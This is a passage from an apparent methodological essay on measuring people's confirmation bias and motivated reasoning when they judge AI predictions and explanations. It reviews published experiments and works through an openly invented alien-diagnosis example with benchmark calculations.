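The explanations didn't make people more likely to follow the AI. In both groups, participants switched in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust (a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55), but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The groups didn't differ significantly in switching or trust.

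Participants also had good reason not to switch. The researchers chose the AI's predictions after seeing each person's answers, so that the AI contradicted about half of the person's correct answers and was itself correct on five songs. If someone had judged seven songs correctly, the AI contradicted three of their correct answers and one of their wrong ones, so it was right in only one of the four disagreements. A low rate of switching in this study is therefore not evidence that people clung to their beliefs.

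The two studies may have had different results because people have opinions about songs but know little about water chemistry. Neither study included real explanations, so they can't show what an informative one would have added.

### What to measure and what to preregister

After each output, participants should decide whether to accept it and estimate the chance that it is right, because researchers can learn little from the decision alone when the system agrees with the participant.

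The time participants spend on an explanation is a rough measure of how closely they scrutinize it, but it has to be measured separately from the time they take to decide. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that participants took 2.7 seconds on average after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction. However, the clock started after the recording had finished, so these times measure how long participants took to decide, not how closely they listened.

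Researchers can measure scrutiny better by planting flaws in the explanations. For example, a chart might show the applicant's debt as £9,000 when the figure in his file is £4,000. Some of the Eurovision explanations contained such a flaw by accident, and no participant mentioned it. These explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly seen only the title, artist, country and lyrics.

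The experimenter should put flaws in the same share of charts whether the AI's output agrees or disagrees with the participant, and whether it is right or wrong. The experimenter should also tell participants this, pay them for each flaw they find and deduct money for false alarms. Participants then have no good reason to check disagreeing outputs more closely, and unbiased participants should find as many flaws in charts that support their view as in charts that don't. But the payment will make people read more carefully than they would at work, so this test is best run last.

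Before collecting data, experimenters should publish the benchmark formula, the accuracies they will put into it, the interaction they will test and the result that would count against bias. Otherwise they can look at the results first and choose whichever standard makes those results interesting.

The results of Kovach and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Participants who were almost certain that someone was under 21 gave an average 2.5% chance that the person was older, and they raised it to 32% when the AI said "over 21". That increase was too large, because the AI said "over 21" for 83% of the people over that age and 30% of those under it. An unbiased person would have gone from 2.5% to only about 7%, and even someone who started at 10%, the highest estimate in this group, should have stopped at 24%. Yet participants still thought that the AI was probably wrong, which could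 be mistaken for confirmation bias.

By contrast, participants who already put the chance that the person was over 21 above 62% hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed, although someone who started at 70% should have risen to 87%. Measured against their stated beliefs, these participants gave too much weight to contradiction and too little to agreement, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. But their first judgements were right only 62% of the time, so if they suspected they had been overconfident, a large change after contradiction was sensible.

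### A worked example with invented data

In a hypothetical study, 300 people learn to diagnose alien patients. A random half learn to use green spots, and the other half learn to use a fast pulse. Each sign gives the right diagnosis for 60 of 80 test patients. The AI system also diagnoses 60 correctly, and its errors are independent of the errors from either sign. The experimenter tells participants how accurate the system and their own sign are.

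A third of the participants see no chart, a third see a chart that looks the same for every patient, and a third see real charts. Some of the real charts show that the system relied on a faulty sensor. Participants know that this happens for 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. Each participant with real charts then sees the following cases, whichever sign she learned:

| | System right | System wrong | Chance the output is right |
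|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, sensor working | 36 | 2 | 95% |
| Agrees, sensor faulty | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Disagrees, sensor working | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| Disagrees, sensor faulty | 3 | 9 | 25% |

An unbiased participant will trust an output more when it agrees with her, so the study should test whether a faulty sensor counts as much against an output that agrees with her as against one that disagrees. The fault should divide the odds that the output is right by six in both cases, from 18:1 to 3:1 when the output agrees and from 2:1 to 1:3 when it disagrees.

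The experimenter therefore has to use odds to test whether the faulty sensor's effect on trust depends on whether the system agrees with the participant. The faulty sensor would lower even an unbiased participant's trust by 20 percentage points when the system agrees with her and by 42 when it disagrees. If the experimenter compared those drops, he would wrongly conclude that she excused faults in outputs she liked.

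For 40 of the patients, the two signs point to opposite answers, so each output agrees with one half of the participants and contradicts the other. The main analysis uses only these patients. The 100 people with real charts make 600 judgements of agreeing outputs with a faulty sensor and 1,400 with a working one, and the same numbers for disagreeing outputs. Participants can't tell which patients these are, so the benchmark is still the one in the table. Suppose they typically give these answers:

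| | Unbiased participant | Participants with real charts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, sensor working | 95% | 94% |
| Agrees, sensor faulty | 75% | 88% |
| Disagrees, sensor working | 67% | 65% |
| Disagrees, sensor faulty | 25% | 26% |

When participants saw a faulty sensor, they divided the odds by about 5.3 if the system disagreed with them, close to the correct figure of six, but by only 2.1 if it agreed. The fault therefore reduced the odds by a factor about 2.5 times as large when the system disagreed, and that ratio should have been 1. Suppose the interval around 2.5 runs from 1.8 to 3.4.

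Suppose also that participants in both control groups were about 90% sure of outputs that matched their beliefs and 50% sure of those that didn't, as they should have been without useful charts. This would suggest that they drew the right conclusion from agreement itself and that merely seeing a chart didn't change their trust. We would then conclude that people showed confirmation bias in how they used the real charts. Everyone judged the same outputs and charts, and participants' beliefs were randomly assigned. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation, because nobody had a stake in whether an imaginary alien was ill.

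To identify the kind of bias, the experimenter can ask participants after each chart whether the sensor was faulty. If they answer equally accurately whether the system agrees or disagrees with them, they noticed the fault but gave it too little weight. If they miss the fault more often when the system agrees, they were reading less carefully in those cases, which may partly have been a sensible use of their time.

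This design depends on the five cases in which the participant and the system make the same mistake. With 16 patients instead of 80, there would be only one such case. If the sensor were working in that case, the system would be right every time it agreed with the participant and the sensor was faulty. A participant who had noticed this pattern in practice cases would correctly ignore faulty sensors whenever the system agreed with her, and the experimenter would wrongly call her biased.

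If every participant judges the same patient, recruiting more people won't help, because anything unusual about that patient would affect all their answers. Even with many cases, a rare outcome can make an estimate very imprecise. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues estimated that contradiction by the system multiplied the odds of changing a diagnosis by 230, but the interval ran from 61 to 865 because participants changed their answer in only 4 of the 324 cases where the system agreed.

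The experimenter needs more patients or a harder task. If the signs and the system were each right 60% of the time instead of 75%, they would make the same mistake in 16% of cases (about 13 of the 80) instead of 6%. The experimenter would have to tell participants the lower accuracies and recalculate the benchmark, because agreement between less accurate sources is weaker evidence. An unbiased participant without a chart would then be 69% sure of an output that agreed with her, instead of 90%.

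## Designing a study that detects motivated reasoning

Nobody in the alien study had a reason to hope that a patient was ill, but loan officers often have hopes about an applicant. People tend to believe what they hope is true, so when users trust a congenial output more than an uncongenial one, they may simply be trusting the one that matches what they already believed.

Suppose an officer earns a bonus whenever an applicant repays, and is 80% sure that this one will. If she knows as little about the system as the officer in the earlier benchmark and reasons without bias, she will be 90% sure that a prediction of repayment is correct and 37% sure that a prediction of default is correct. The 53-point gap comes entirely from her prior belief that the applicant will repay. An experimenter who recorded her bonus but not that belief might attribute the whole gap to the bonus.

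To detect motivated reasoning, the experimenter has to make an output more welcome without also making it more believable.

### Two standard designs that confuse wishes with beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two common designs often fail to show whether political motivation changed participants' reasoning. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same study methods to everyone, but tell some participants that the study reached a politically congenial conclusion and others an uncongenial one. In "party cues", researchers give everyone the same information, but tell some participants that their own side endorses it and others that the other side does. If participants judge the congenial version more favorably, researchers commonly infer that political motivation changed their reasoning.

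That inference is valid only if the assigned version affects reasoning solely through motivation, a condition known as excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that these designs often violate it. Changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what participants already believe, which can justify a difference in trust. Changing the endorser may also change how reliable the source seems. For example, a voter who thinks her party is usually right has a reason to trust its endorsement that doesn't depend on what she wants to be true.

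The same problem would affect an experiment on AI explanations. An experimenter might switch the outcome by showing loan officers the same chart with a prediction of either repayment or default. The experimenter might switch the endorser by telling them that either their own bank or a rival had built the system. In both cases, officers could have good reasons to trust one version more.

This criticism doesn't show that people reason without bias. Similarly, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* argues that the findings of climate change research fit motivated reasoning, but could equally well come from people who want to be accurate and disagree about which evidence is credible.

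Some recent measures have the same weakness. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) quizzed people in Austria, Germany and the UK on news about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. They define motivated reasoning as how much more likely a person is to answer correctly when the right answer fits her views than when it conflicts with them. But someone who didn't care which answers were true, and answered every question from her general beliefs, would get all the fitting items right and all the conflicting ones wrong, which would give her the highest possible score for motivated reasoning.

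Cefala and colleagues found a larger gap than earlier studies that used easier questions, and suggest that motives have more influence when a topic is hard. But people also have little to go on except their general beliefs when a topic is hard, so either motives or those beliefs could explain the larger gap.

### Ways around the criticism

To detect motivated reasoning, researchers have designed studies that try to hold beliefs or information constant. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) ran four studies with 4,010 participants in total. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew whether its results were congenial, and these blinded judgements served as an impartial benchmark for the judgements of participants who knew the results. They also modelled preferences and prior beliefs separately, and found that each independently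 biased the unblinded judgements.

Blinding shows that knowing the result changed people's opinion of the study, but not that the change was unjustified, because a surprising result can be a reason to suspect the methods. An effect of preferences separate from that of beliefs is better evidence of motivated reasoning, but isolating it depends on how accurately the researchers measured beliefs.

Suppose wishes have no effect on participants' ratings, but beliefs and wishes correlate at 0.7 and the question about beliefs has a reliability of 0.8. A regression that includes both will still give wishes about a third as much weight as beliefs, because wishes predict part of the belief that the question failed to measure. An experimenter can reduce this problem by asking about beliefs in several ways, but can remove it only by randomly assigning what participants wish for.

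Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, detect motivated reasoning using the order in which people receive information, which shouldn't affect an unbiased person's conclusion. But if learning something makes a person want a particular conclusion to be true, she may interpret everything she reads afterwards differently. That desire should then affect her conclusion more if she acquires it before seeing the evidence than if she acquires it afterwards.

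In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered six state ballot proposals. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could choose which real endorsements to show without deceiving anyone. Participants saw the endorsements either before or after a reason for or against the proposal. They rated reasons that fitted their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. The endorsements had no greater effect when they came first, so the researchers found no sign that party loyalty had changed how people read the reasons. In an ordinary study, the higher ratings and the influence of the endorsements could both be taken for motivated reasoning.

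In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learnt their side only after reading the evidence, people arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having a side to defend while reading therefore seems to have affected how people used the evidence. But people who expect to argue for a proposal have a practical reason to look for points in its favour, so the effect need not have been wishful thinking.

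### Messages that say nothing about their source

Thaler avoids the problem of prior beliefs by giving participants messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing about the source. In one question, participants estimate the murder and manslaughter rate in the United States in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before he became president. Thaler assumes that Republicans want the 2016 rate to be high and Democrats want it to be low.

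The experiment has three steps:

1. The participant gives her median estimate, the number that she thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. She loses a point for each unit by which she misses the answer, and stating her median maximises her expected score.
2. She sees a message that the answer is higher or lower than her estimate. It comes from one of two sources, chosen at random. "True News" is always right, and "Fake News" is always wrong.
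3. Without learning which source sent the message, she gives the chance that it was True News, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. She earns more points the closer her answer is to the truth.

Suppose she estimates 60. If she answered honestly, she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below 60. True News would send "higher" if the rate is above 60, and Fake News would send it if the rate is below. Since both sources are equally likely to send "higher", the message is no evidence about which one she has, and the same is true of "lower". If she thought the sources equally likely at the start, she should answer 5 in 10 after either message.

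Thaler's model adds one term to the usual calculation:

ln(odds of True News after the message) = ln(odds before) + ln[P(message | True News) / P(message | Fake News)] + φ(m_T − m_F).

The middle term is the evidence in the message. Both probabilities are one half, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero. In the last term, m_T is how much the participant would like the message to have come from True News, and m_F is how much she would like it to have come from Fake News. Susceptibility, φ, is how much these wishes affect her judgement. It is zero for an unbiased person and positive for a motivated one, who reasons as if she had received extra evidence for what she wants to be true.

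The design also rules out several other errors as explanations for a difference in ratings. Someone may hold too firmly to her initial opinion of the sources, forget it too readily, or respond too weakly to evidence. These errors would not make her rate the two messages differently, because neither message contains evidence for her to misjudge. Confirmation bias would not do so either, because she considers the answer equally likely to be above or below her median.

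Earlier experiments mostly gave people informative good or bad news, for example about their own abilities. Thaler lists three that found a stronger response to good news and five that found no such difference. People in these experiments usually respond too weakly to all news, which makes it hard to detect a smaller effect of what they want to believe.

### Results and rival explanations

Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 and analysed 987 people who passed his attention and comprehension checks. On nine political topics, participants rated messages that favoured their preferred party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that favoured the other party (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and was larger for people with stronger party preferences. A preregistered replication with new participants a year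 later confirmed the result.

Participants also judged messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. They trusted welcome political messages 3.7 points more than neutral ones, and unwelcome political messages 4.8 points less. Their bias therefore led them both to trust welcome messages too much and to trust unwelcome ones too little.

Participants trusted Fake News 6.0 points more than True News on the political topics, but did not trust it more on neutral topics. Thaler attributes the gap on political topics to earlier motivated reasoning. A Republican who wants the murder rate to be high will tend to start with too high an estimate, so the true message will usually be that the rate is lower, which she doesn't want to hear.

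These results depend on participants reporting their true medians, and a fairly small error in those reports could produce the whole effect. Suppose a participant actually thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer lies on the side of her estimate that her party prefers. If she then reasoned without bias, she would be 54.5% sure that a congenial message is true and 45.5% sure that an uncongenial one is, a gap of nine points.

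Thaler considered several ways this might happen. Participants might confuse the median with the mean, which differ when beliefs are lopsided, but his results were similar for people whose estimates lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. Participants might also deliberately give extreme estimates so that they could easily tell which source was lying. But in the first round they didn't yet know they would have to judge a source, and their scores were much the same as in later rounds.

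He finds it harder to rule out that people give a hasty first estimate and then move towards their party's view when they think again. Participants spent almost the same time on congenial and uncongenial messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which suggests that they didn't think longer about the congenial ones. But thinking again could move people towards their party's view after either kind of message, so the similar times don't rule out this explanation.

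Participants might also misunderstand Fake News. If they thought it sent false and true messages at random, an unbiased person would still learn nothing. But someone might think fake news is usually hostile to her party. If she expected Fake News to send uncongenial messages 60% of the time and True News to send them half the time, she should be 56% sure that a congenial message was true and 45% sure that an uncongenial one was. This would again explain the result without wishful thinking.

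Thaler tested this with the half of participants who made a second estimate after seeing the message. People with this misunderstanding should have learnt more from a congenial message than from an uncongenial one they trusted equally. Once he accounted for participants' trust ratings, he found no clear difference. Some participants may still have had this misunderstanding, but the data give little reason to think that it explains the main result.

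Finally, participants might have been cheering for their party without believing what they said. Thaler argues that someone cheering this way would already have given a partisan first estimate and would have no reason to move further. But participants were more likely to revise their estimates toward a congenial message. That makes cheering a less likely explanation, although someone who cheered at every opportunity might move their second estimate too.

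### Adapting the design to AI explanations

In an AI version, the two news sources become two systems, and each message comes with an explanation. Random stakes can also replace party loyalty, which deals with the problem of inaccurate medians. Each round would have five steps:

1. The officer estimates how many of the bank's last 1,000 borrowers with heavy card debt defaulted. She gives 120 as her median.
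2. A coin toss decides whether she can win £5 if the true number is above 120 or if it is below.
3. The computer picks System A, which is always right, or System B, which is always wrong, with equal probability and without telling her which.
4. The system's output is "higher" or "lower", with an explanation.
5. She gives the chance that the output came from System A.

Since the officer makes her estimate before the coin toss, her stake can't influence it. Her median may still be inaccurate, but such errors will be equally common among people who win if the number is high and people who win if it is low. The same applies to odd ideas about the systems, such as a suspicion that a bad system exaggerates defaults, because the coin toss doesn't affect them. Names like System A and System B should also raise fewer suspicions than "Fake News".

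Both systems must use the same template for their explanations. For example, every explanation might read, "Debt and time in the job had the most weight, and they point to a number above yours", with "below" replacing "above" when the output is "lower". Otherwise the explanation becomes evidence about the source. If 60% of System A's explanations mentioned debt and only 40% of System B's did, an unbiased officer who saw debt mentioned should raise her trust from 50% to 60%. This 10-point rise is more than twice the shift that wishes caused in the average participant in Thaler's experiment.

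An explanation made from a template in which only one word changes is rather empty. If the experimenter uses substantive reasons instead, the case for "higher" may be stronger than the case for "lower", and unbiased people will then trust one output more. The experimenter can still detect motivated reasoning by comparing people who see the same output and reasons but have opposite stakes, because the reasons are worth the same to both groups on average.

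Suppose officers give an average rating of 54.5% to congenial outputs and 45.5% to uncongenial ones. With a prior of 50%, the log odds before the output are zero and the evidence term is zero, so only the motive term is left:

ln(0.545 / 0.455) = 0.18.

The motive term is −0.18 for uncongenial outputs. A term of 0.18 multiplies the odds by 1.2, so the officer's hope of winning £5 affects her as much as a piece of evidence that is right 54.5% of the time.

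The experimenter should compare groups in log odds because the same motive term produces different gaps in percentage points. If the officers knew that the computer picked System A 80% of the time, a motive term of 0.18 would move them to 83% after a congenial output and 77% after an uncongenial one. The gap would shrink from nine points to six, although their wishes would have influenced them just as much.

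Real participants may also start from a prior other than the one the experimenter intended. In Thaler's experiment the average rating was 57.4%, which implies ratings of roughly 62% for congenial messages and 53% for uncongenial ones. The experimenter can then take half the difference between the log odds of these two ratings, which is again about 0.18. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so the simplest option is a scale from 5% to 95%.

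Another group should see the outputs without explanations, to show what the explanations contribute. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people need a respectable justification for the conclusion they want, predicts a larger motive term when the system supplies one. If the ratings without explanations were 52% and 48%, the motive term would be 0.08, and the explanations would have more than doubled the influence of the officers' wishes. Thaler notes that his design can't separate how strong a wish is from how easily it sways a person. But if both groups have the same stakes, a difference between them is more likely to come from how easily they are swayed.

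This comparison needs a large sample. In this example, the gap grows by five percentage points, from four to nine. If each participant answers about as many questions as in Thaler's experiment and the answers vary as much, the standard error of that increase would be about 2.5 points with 100 people in each of the two groups, and about 0.85 points with 900 in each.

The design sacrifices realism. Little and Nunnari point out that most real-world information doesn't reveal whether the truth lies above or below a person's estimate. Real AI systems are neither always right nor always wrong, and users usually have a belief about the answer. A motive term from this experiment would show that wishes can affect trust in an explained output, but a bank couldn't use it to determine how large the effect is in the workplace.

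### Stakes, performance and pay

Randomly assigned stakes can also work in a more natural task, where officers judge individual applicants and see ordinary predictions and charts. The bonus should then depend on whether the applicant repaid, not on what the officer decides. An officer paid for each loan she approved might follow a prediction of repayment out of self-interest, even while believing it was wrong.

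The officer also needs to know that a coin toss set her stake. Otherwise she may take it as a hint, since a bank might pay for repayments because it expects plenty of them. If she will win £5 when the man repays, she could also hedge by exaggerating the chance of default, so that she earns something for accuracy if he defaults. The experimenter can prevent this by randomly choosing whether to pay her for the stake or for her accuracy, never both.

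The order test from the ballot experiments would help show whether the officers' stake changes how they read the chart or only their final answers. Half the officers would learn their stake before they read the chart and half afterwards. If the stake changes how they read, it should have more influence on those who knew it beforehand. If it has the same influence in both groups, it probably affected only their answers.

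A stake of £5 may be too small for participants to care about, so a null result could mean either that they resisted motivated reasoning or that they had no motive for it. People care more about their own abilities. Thaler asked participants how they had scored compared with 100 others, and they trusted a message about their score more when it favoured them. In an AI version, the system could tell each participant that her result was higher or lower than she guessed, using the same template for the explanation in both cases.

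Experimenters can't randomly assign a wish to do well, as they can a stake, because hardly anyone hopes to have done badly. They therefore have to rely on the participant's median, which again raises the problem of hasty estimates. The mix of participants also matters, since Thaler reports that in separate work on performance, only men systematically favoured good news about themselves, while women were unbiased on average.

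Experimenters can also pay people for accuracy, as Thaler did throughout, but his payments barely penalized small biases. The scoring rule deducts points according to the square of the error, so a participant who answered 54.5% when she should have answered 50% lost an average of 0.2 points out of 100. Each point was worth at most one cent, so someone who enjoyed believing the best of her party lost at most about a fifth of a cent per question for a bias of that size.

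An experimenter could randomly offer some people a much larger reward for accuracy. If the gap in reported trust between congenial and uncongenial outputs then shrank, there would be at least three possible reasons. People might have believed the congenial outputs before and now be correcting themselves. They might never have believed them, and have stopped claiming to because it could lose them the larger reward. Or they might have been answering carelessly from their prior beliefs, and now be reading the explanations properly.

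A gap that remained despite payment for accuracy would be just as ambiguous, because it could come from sincere motivated reasoning, honest differences in belief, or a reward that was still too small. Hutmacher and colleagues also argue that a person can strongly want to be accurate and still want a particular answer. Researchers can therefore use payment to learn how much effort and honesty matter, but they need to assign stakes at random to learn whether wanting a particular answer affected trust.

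### Evidence about AI

Two experiments have tested for motivated reasoning in how people judge AI. Neither used explanations of individual outputs, so both provide only indirect evidence about trust in explanations.

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, asked German adults to interpret the results of supposed evaluation studies. For one sample of 1,692 people, the studies compared AI with clerks in processing parking permits. For another sample of 2,464, they compared self-driving cars with conventional ones, and AI with psychiatric experts in predicting whether prisoners would reoffend.

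In one version of the parking table, 348 people were satisfied with the clerks and 98 dissatisfied, while 202 were satisfied with the AI and 41 dissatisfied. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but the AI had a higher satisfaction rate (83% against 78%). In another version, the researchers swapped the numbers so that the clerks did better. Other participants saw the same numbers with neutral labels, such as Municipality A and Municipality B.

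With neutral labels, participants' attitudes to AI did not affect how often they read the parking table correctly. With the real labels, they were about 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral group to be right if the correct answer strongly suited their attitudes, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly conflicted with them. The effect was similarly strong for self-driving cars. For predictions about prisoners, participants became less accurate when the results conflicted with their attitudes, but not more accurate when the results suited them.

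These participants clearly made mistakes, because the question was which option did better according to the table, and their opinion of AI was irrelevant to that. But the experiment switches outcomes, so it is open to the objection from Tappin and colleagues. The attitude questionnaire covers how people feel about AI, but also whether they think it is useful and whether it makes errors, so it measures beliefs as well as wishes.

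Neutral labels don't solve this, because they remove both beliefs and wishes. Suppose 40% of participants never work out the percentages. With neutral labels they guess, and half are right. With the real labels they pick whichever option they believe is better, so all are right if the table fits their belief and none are if it doesn't. Accuracy would then be 20 points above or below the neutral group's, even though nobody had any wishes about the answer. Many participants may have struggled, since only 52% of answers to the parking question with real labels were correct.

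Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. Views on regulation are closer to a political preference than to a belief about performance, and they had much less consistent effects, as one would expect if beliefs caused most of the errors. But a single question about regulation is a crude measure, and people may not feel strongly about the subject.

Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, tested whether people are less biased when they think an AI wrote what they are reading. They recruited 477 people to read an article for or against gender-neutral language in German, and told them that either a journalist or a news algorithm had written it. A human had written both versions, with wording as similar as possible. Participants rated the article's credibility from 1 to 7. The main analysis left out people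 with no opinion on the issue.

Participants found the article more credible when it agreed with them. In the regression, the difference was 1.38 points when they thought a journalist had written it and 0.74 when they thought an AI had. The AI label narrowed the gap by lowering trust in articles that agreed with participants, and had no detectable effect on trust in articles that disagreed with them.

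Wischnewski and Krämer measured participants' opinions about gender-neutral language, but not what they wished were true. They compared participants with people who had no opinion, and concluded that those who agreed with an article trusted it too much. But someone who has thought about gender-neutral language and opposes it may sincerely find the arguments against it more accurate, so agreement could have raised trust without any motivated reasoning. Since agreement can justify some extra trust, people without an opinion aren't an unbiased benchmark for people who have one.

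The effect of the AI label is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the label at random and the articles were the same. It shows that the label changed how much agreement mattered to readers, but not that it made them less biased. An unbiased reader learns more from agreement when she is less sure how reliable a source is. If she thinks some journalists are excellent and others terrible, but that news algorithms are all much the same, agreement should raise her trust in a journalist more than in an algorithm.

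Randomly assigning stakes would have helped in both experiments. Hemesath and Tepe could have chosen an option by coin toss and offered participants a small prize if it turned out to have the better results. Wischnewski and Krämer would have needed a factual question, because their topic has no right answer for a prize to depend on.

### Telling the causes of trust apart

To detect both confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, an experimenter can assign beliefs and stakes separately. In the alien study, the experimenter would randomly choose which sign of illness to teach each participant, then separately toss a coin to determine whether she won money when a patient was ill or when he was healthy. The outputs would then include all four combinations of agreeing or disagreeing with her belief and being welcome or unwelcome.

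A faulty sensor should divide the odds that an output is right by six in each combination. Suppose participants instead divide them by these numbers:

| | Unwelcome output | Welcome output |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with her belief | 6 | 3 |
| Agrees with her belief | 4 | 2 |

Participants treated the fault correctly only when they neither agreed with the output nor wanted it to be right. Agreeing with the output reduced the fault's effect by a factor of 1.5 whether or not they wanted it to be right, which suggests confirmation bias. Wanting it to be right halved the effect whether or not they agreed with it, which suggests motivated reasoning. If participants had always wanted the outputs they agreed with to be right, and no others, the experimenter would have seen only an effect of 6 when neither condition held and 2 when both did, and couldn't have said how much each contributed to the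 difference.

If the sensor makes little difference in all four cells, participants probably aren't reading the charts. They may also stop reading only when they agree with an output or welcome it, which would look like one of the two biases in this table. Asking participants about the sensor, as in the original alien study, would help show when they had stopped reading.

The next table shows the results each cause of trust would produce on its own, in large samples where the experimenter has told participants how accurate the system is. In a real study, several causes may act at once, and the results will then be a mixture of these patterns.

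| What the experimenter changes | Calibrated trust | Confirmation bias | Motivated reasoning | Inattention to explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output agrees with the user's belief | Trust in the output rises by the benchmark amount | Trust can rise by more than the benchmark | Trust rises by the benchmark amount if she has no stake | Trust can rise by the benchmark amount, since she still sees the output |
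| A coin toss makes the output welcome | No change | No change | Trust rises | No change |
| "Higher" or "lower" than her median, from a source of unknown honesty | Equal trust in both messages | Equal trust in both messages | More trust in the welcome message | Equal trust in both messages |
| The explanation contains a relevant fault | The odds fall by the correct factor in every case | The odds fall by too little when she agrees with the output | The odds fall by too little when she welcomes the output | The odds hardly fall in any case |
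| She learns her stake before the explanation instead of after it | No change | No change | The stake has more effect | No change |
| An uninformative explanation replaces a real one | Trust follows the output alone | Trust may still rise if the explanation seems to fit her belief | Trust may still rise if the explanation seems to justify her wish | No change |
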